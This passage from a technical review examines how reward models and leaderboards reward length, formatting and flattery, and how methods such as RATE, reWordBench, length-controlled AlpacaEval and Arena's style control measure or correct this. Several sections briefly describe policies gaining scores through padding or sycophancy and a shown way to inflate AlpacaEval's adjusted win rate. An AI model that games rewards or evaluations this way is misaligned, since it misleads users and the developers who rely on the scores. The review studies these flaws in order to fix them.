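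Padding does seem to increase the error. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred responses to be longer or more sycophantic without changing the facts, and the original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. This looks more like a penalty on padding and flattery than evidence that the measure filters out style, which is how the researchers interpret it, because a measure that ignored style would favour neither version. The error has almost no correlation with length across responses, but that comparison again mixes responses to different prompts.

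Real training probably doesn't reach the solution in the formula. For their larger reward model, the researchers set k to 64,000, so a difference in error of 0.001 shifts the expression inside σ by 64. Differences of that size must be common, since about 7% of training pairs exceeded 0.005. A shift of 64 is far larger than any normal reward gap, so the correction acts almost like a filter that ignores labels where the chosen response strays further and applies the others at full strength. Unlike the subtraction in the formula, a filter could weaken a length bias by discarding many of the labels where the padded response was chosen.

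The regularised reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 86.83% on RewardBench, compared with 83.22% for an ordinary reward model and 85.93% for Lu and colleagues' adaptation of RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter version, RRM scored higher than the regularised model, 75.51% to 74.54%. Lu and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose k, which probably inflates their method's scores slightly.

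In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94% and the average response became 3% shorter, while the ordinary win rate stayed at 40.99%. The rewriting tests showed larger changes. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, the ordinary reward model's preferences split about 75 to 25, and the regularised model's split 52 to 48. Given two long versions, one of which drifted off topic, the ordinary model scored the relevant one higher 50.0% of the time and the regularised model did so 64.2% of the time.

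The method uses information from outside the labels, so it could counteract a habit that every rater shares, but that information concerns only relevance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a false answer on the right topic can have a low error. The method also counts refusing a dangerous request as straying from it, so they switch the correction off when the chosen response's error is more than 0.005 higher than the rejected response's. The smaller model's accuracy on safety was 65.7% with that limit effectively removed and 79.1% with it, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary reward model.

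### Naming what to remove or what to keep

Developers can also supply the missing information by naming the artifact. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* uses mutual information, as InfoRM does, but minimises the information that the predicted preference carries about a bias the developer specifies. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains particular numbers in a sparse representation to stand for length, sycophancy, confidence and other attributes. It learns them from controlled rewrites. A separate term absorbs the changes that all rewrites share, so that they aren't counted as changes in an attribute such as length. These methods can act on an artifact even when every rater rewards it, because a person has decided that it shouldn't count.

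Raters can instead name the qualities the reward should depend on. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks raters to give a reason with each choice, such as "avoids collisions" for a robot's movement. The method turns the reason into a direction in the representation and trains the score to depend mainly on features along that direction. When the link between preferences and incidental features changed, its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. A stated reason gives the network more information than a choice alone, but raters can't report habits they don't notice.

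## Testing whether a reward model still responds to artifacts

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an artifact is not a reliable way to check whether a reward model still responds to it, because the two groups may also differ in correctness. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, regardless of length. If 70% of the long answers in the test data are correct but only 40% of the short ones are, long answers will score 0.3 higher on average. A developer would mistake this difference for a length bias.

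Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can also hide a real bias. If 40% of the long answers and 70% of the short ones are correct, a reward model that adds 1 for correctness and 0.3 for length will give both groups the same average score. The two groups differ in correctness as well as length, but the developer wants to know how a response's score would change if someone changed only its length.

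### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a paper first posted in 2024, estimate this effect with the help of a language model. Call the two versions of a response Y(1), which has the attribute, and Y(0), which lacks it but is otherwise identical. The average treatment effect is

ATE = average of r(x, Y(1)) − r(x, Y(0))

A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the researchers ask GPT-4o to write the other. They might tell it to make a film review negative and change nothing else.

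GPT-4o is bad at changing nothing else. In one test the researchers added typos to reviews that start with a vowel, then asked for a version that starts with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. The scores for one review show the problem and the remedy:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

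Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is what we'd expect if the first letter is irrelevant to the score.

RATE always compares the two rewrites. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. A response that already has the attribute contributes

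r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

and a response that lacks it contributes

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all responses estimates the average treatment effect (ATE). The researchers also average the two groups separately, since making a helpful response unhelpful may change its score more than making an unhelpful one helpful. The subtraction uses two texts rewritten by GPT-4o, not the original, so GPT-4o's habitual corrections appear in both and cancel.

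Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions:

- The accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so GPT-4o is no more likely to fix typos when it makes a review positive than when it makes it negative.
- The reward is a sum of two parts. One depends on the accidental changes, and the other on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone.

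The first assumption can easily fail for length. If GPT-4o adds headings whenever it lengthens a response and drops them whenever it shortens one, the second rewrite doesn't cancel out the change in headings, and RATE's estimate of the reward for length includes any reward for headings. The second assumption fails if, for example, the reward model penalises typos more heavily in long responses. The estimate also depends on whether GPT-4o is told to add detail or padding.

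### Where the estimates differ

In the vowel test, the researchers put typos into a growing share of the words. The naive comparison and the single rewrite both showed an increasingly harmful effect of starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. They also used a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. That effect should be close to zero. As they selected reviews to make length correlate more strongly with positive sentiment, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

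On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of these models was developed to fix the biases of another, including its length bias. According to RATE's estimates, its developers reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison indicated, and they may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

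Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared two rewrites, and their reward models still chose the longer version far more often than people did.

The method is cheap (rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60), but it only measures how strongly a score responds to an attribute. Someone still has to decide whether the score should respond to it. Reber and colleagues also do not determine how an effect on scores influences a trained policy. An average effect could miss a bias that appears only among the highest-scoring responses, the ones best-of-N sampling selects.

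### Edits that should not change the ranking

RATE needs a named attribute. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead applies 28 kinds of small edits to the items in RewardBench and checks whether the reward model still prefers the correct response. Some are templates that keep the meaning by construction, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate noise in real inputs, such as typos, paraphrases, or English translated into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety, for instance by renaming the variables in a program.

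The researchers mostly compare rankings rather than scores because few edits are perfectly neutral. Adding ten quotation marks makes a response uglier, so a reward model could reasonably lower its score. But if both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still score higher. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% means the edit reversed the preference in at least 15% of pairs. It may have reversed more, because any pairs that changed from wrong to right would offset some of the losses.

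The mathematics items had an artifact of their own. The final answer was in a LaTeX box in every correct solution and under a heading in every wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format. Rankings of reward models were also fragile, and the best of seven models that score responses directly lost first place after 18 of the 28 transformations.

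Most of the edits change both responses in the same way, so the benchmark is limited in what it can detect. A reward model that always picked the longer response would make nearly the same choices after typos were added, so its accuracy would barely drop. Swapping the answer formats reveals more because it moves the artifact from the correct response to the wrong one.

A small drop in accuracy can also come from a poor reward model, since a model that guesses at random would show no drop on average. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On reasoning items, the drop shrank from 20.7 to 15.8 points, and accuracy after the edits rose from 65.9% to 69.1%. On safety items, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but accuracy after the edits fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

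### Win rates at equal length

Tests of a trained policy have the same problem, because a policy can win comparisons by writing more. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which estimates a controlled direct effect, adjusts for this with a regression. Dubois and colleagues model the log-odds that a policy's response beats the baseline's as

model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

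The tanh function flattens out, so the first hundred extra words have more effect than the fifth hundred. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting φ, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all 805 instructions.

The prediction is reliable only if the data include responses of similar length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this overlap condition. If a policy always writes twice as much as the baseline, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

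Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but length control without a penalty on large values of φ raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the shortened responses' losses to their length. Adding the penalty lowered the figure to 12.2%.

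The main evidence for the method is that its adjusted scores agree more closely with Chatbot Arena's rankings. The comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Because the comparison uses Arena votes as the standard, it can show that the adjusted scores match voters' preferences better, but not that they measure quality better.

### Style control on Arena

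Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has a similar adjustment for human votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is the strength of a language model, and each z compares the two responses on length, headings, bold type or lists. For a feature with values f_A and f_B, the comparison is (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), rescaled so that all features have the same spread. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference gives 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. Length had the largest coefficient by far. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

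Including the β terms blocks one backdoor path, through model strength. If a strong model always writes long responses, β accounts for its strength, and the style coefficients depend on how responses vary around each model's usual style. But the same model may write more on one prompt because it solved more of the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may be correlated in ways they did not control for, and call their analysis observational.

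*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company returned its search leaderboard to the unadjusted model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The changelog also records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the response on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a term for each bias.

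Style effects also differ between groups of voters. Huang and colleagues ran their own arena for models that AI agents had trained, and estimated a coefficient of 0.294 for lists, compared with 0.031 in Arena's 2024 data. An increase of one standard deviation in list items therefore multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.34 in their arena and by 1.03 in Arena's data.

The agents then received the votes on their models and trained them further. One model's median answer length grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model gained 172 rating points relative to a fixed reference model, even after style control. Answers of 61 tokens are often too short, so much of the gain may reflect better answers. Style control may also have been too weak for such a large change in length, and the votes can't be used to separate the two explanations.

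### Does the adjustment bring rankings closer to capability?

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) ran the most direct check so far. They analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They adjusted the model ranking for formatting alone, and for formatting, length and language together. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with four of the seven capability benchmarks they used.

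| Benchmark | Unadjusted | Formatting | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although every confidence interval included zero. The full adjustment lowered it on six. These results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is closer to capability. They also don't show that style control makes rankings worse, partly because people ask chatbots for many things that science and coding tests don't measure.

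Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations that fit their data equally well. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, in which case adjusting for it removes a bias. Or stronger models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes credit for part of their quality. They recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment.

The result also depends on which features the operator counted. In the French data, a more varied vocabulary raised the odds of winning by 16.8% per standard deviation, compared with 11.0% for bold type, but Arena's four features don't include vocabulary. Arena has developed a separate control for sentiment and gives the same warning about unobserved confounders. Developers have a reason to look for features that the controls leave out. In April 2025, Arena disclosed that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for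 human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

### When the test labels share the bias

Developers usually hold back some preference labels and check how often the reward model agrees with them. If raters share a bias, a better reward model can do worse on this test. Suppose being better adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds of being preferred, being longer adds 1.0, and the better response is longer in 80% of pairs. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 73.0% of the labels, while a program that always picked the longer response would agree with 77.9%.

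A drop in agreement after a correction, like the small one for Crome, is therefore ambiguous until experts examine the disputed pairs.

Arena's AutoEval service, launched in July 2026, uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to rank new language models before enough people have voted on them. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with rankings from human votes. This agreement is strong evidence that the reward model predicts voters' choices, which is its purpose. It would not be evidence against a length bias, because a reward model without that bias would predict biased votes less accurately.

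*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, measures agreement with human votes separately from correctness. Its benchmark, PPE, has 16,038 pairs with human votes and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, whose correctness a program can verify. If a reward model becomes less accurate on the votes but more accurate on the verified answers, it has probably lost a bias, though the two parts contain different kinds of prompts.

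### Judges with artifacts of their own

Most of the win rates for corrected reward models come from language models acting as judges, which have preferences of their own. Length control corrects for only one of these. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges prefer sycophantic answers, so a policy that flatters users could gain on a length-controlled test. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

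Using several judges helps reveal preferences that differ between them. In a comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 was 32.7% when GPT-4 was the judge and 45.5% when Mistral Large was the judge. Self-preference may explain part of this, but the other models also did better when Mistral Large was the judge. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. That makes the ranking more credible, but the judges would also agree if they all favored confident prose.

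Using the same model to generate training data and judge the results can also bias a test. Wu and colleagues used Llama 3 to write the paraphrases for training their reward model and to judge the responses that the reward model selected. These responses won up to 59% of comparisons with those selected by an ordinary reward model. Some of that advantage could come from Llama 3 biases that affected both the paraphrases and the judgments, so a different judge would have made the result more convincing.

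### Planted artifacts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting an artifact themselves, such as "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of the preferred responses. They know the phrase doesn't make a response better, and in the test data they can remove it or add it to the rejected responses instead.

That control also makes the test easier than the real problem. A planted phrase always takes the same form and doesn't make an answer more complete, whereas length, confidence and agreement with the user vary in form and can accompany a more complete answer. A method that removes the effect of a planted phrase can weaken one correlation of that kind, but it may leave a reward for flattery in place, or remove the reward for a necessary extra step along with the reward for padding.

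### A more convincing test

A better test would vary quality and the artifact separately and have a trustworthy standard for quality. For the question about descaling a kettle, experts could approve four responses:

| Response | What a good reward model should do |
|---|---|
| Complete and concise | Score it highest, or tied for highest |
| The same content with padding | Score it no higher than the concise version |
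| Shorter, with a necessary step missing | Score it below both complete versions |
| As long as the padded version, with a dangerous error | Score it below both complete versions |

A reward model that scores longer responses higher may fail on the second row, and one that has learned to score them lower may fail on the third. A model that responds to nothing would pass a test of neutrality but fails on the last two rows.

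Handwritten or rewritten responses may differ from what a policy produces, so the test also needs natural ones. With 32 verified responses to a prompt, as in PPE, a tester can often pair a long wrong answer with a short correct one, and a short wrong answer with a long correct one. Comparing the reward model's accuracy on the two kinds of pair reveals a length bias without any rewriting. The tester can also check whether the highest-scoring of the 32 responses is correct. This tests the top of the score distribution, where a small bias is most harmful.

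Verifiable tasks are of little help in judging advice, tone or flattery. The standard for those has to come from experts who have enough time and the means to check facts, and who don't know which response the method under test prefers. A randomised trial could separately measure how much ordinary raters respond to presentation. In 2024, Li and colleagues hoped to run such trials. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

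The last step is to train a policy on the corrected reward model and have the same experts judge its responses. The testers should also measure features that the correction didn't target, such as confidence and agreement with the user, because training may increase these features if they still raise the reward when longer responses no longer do.
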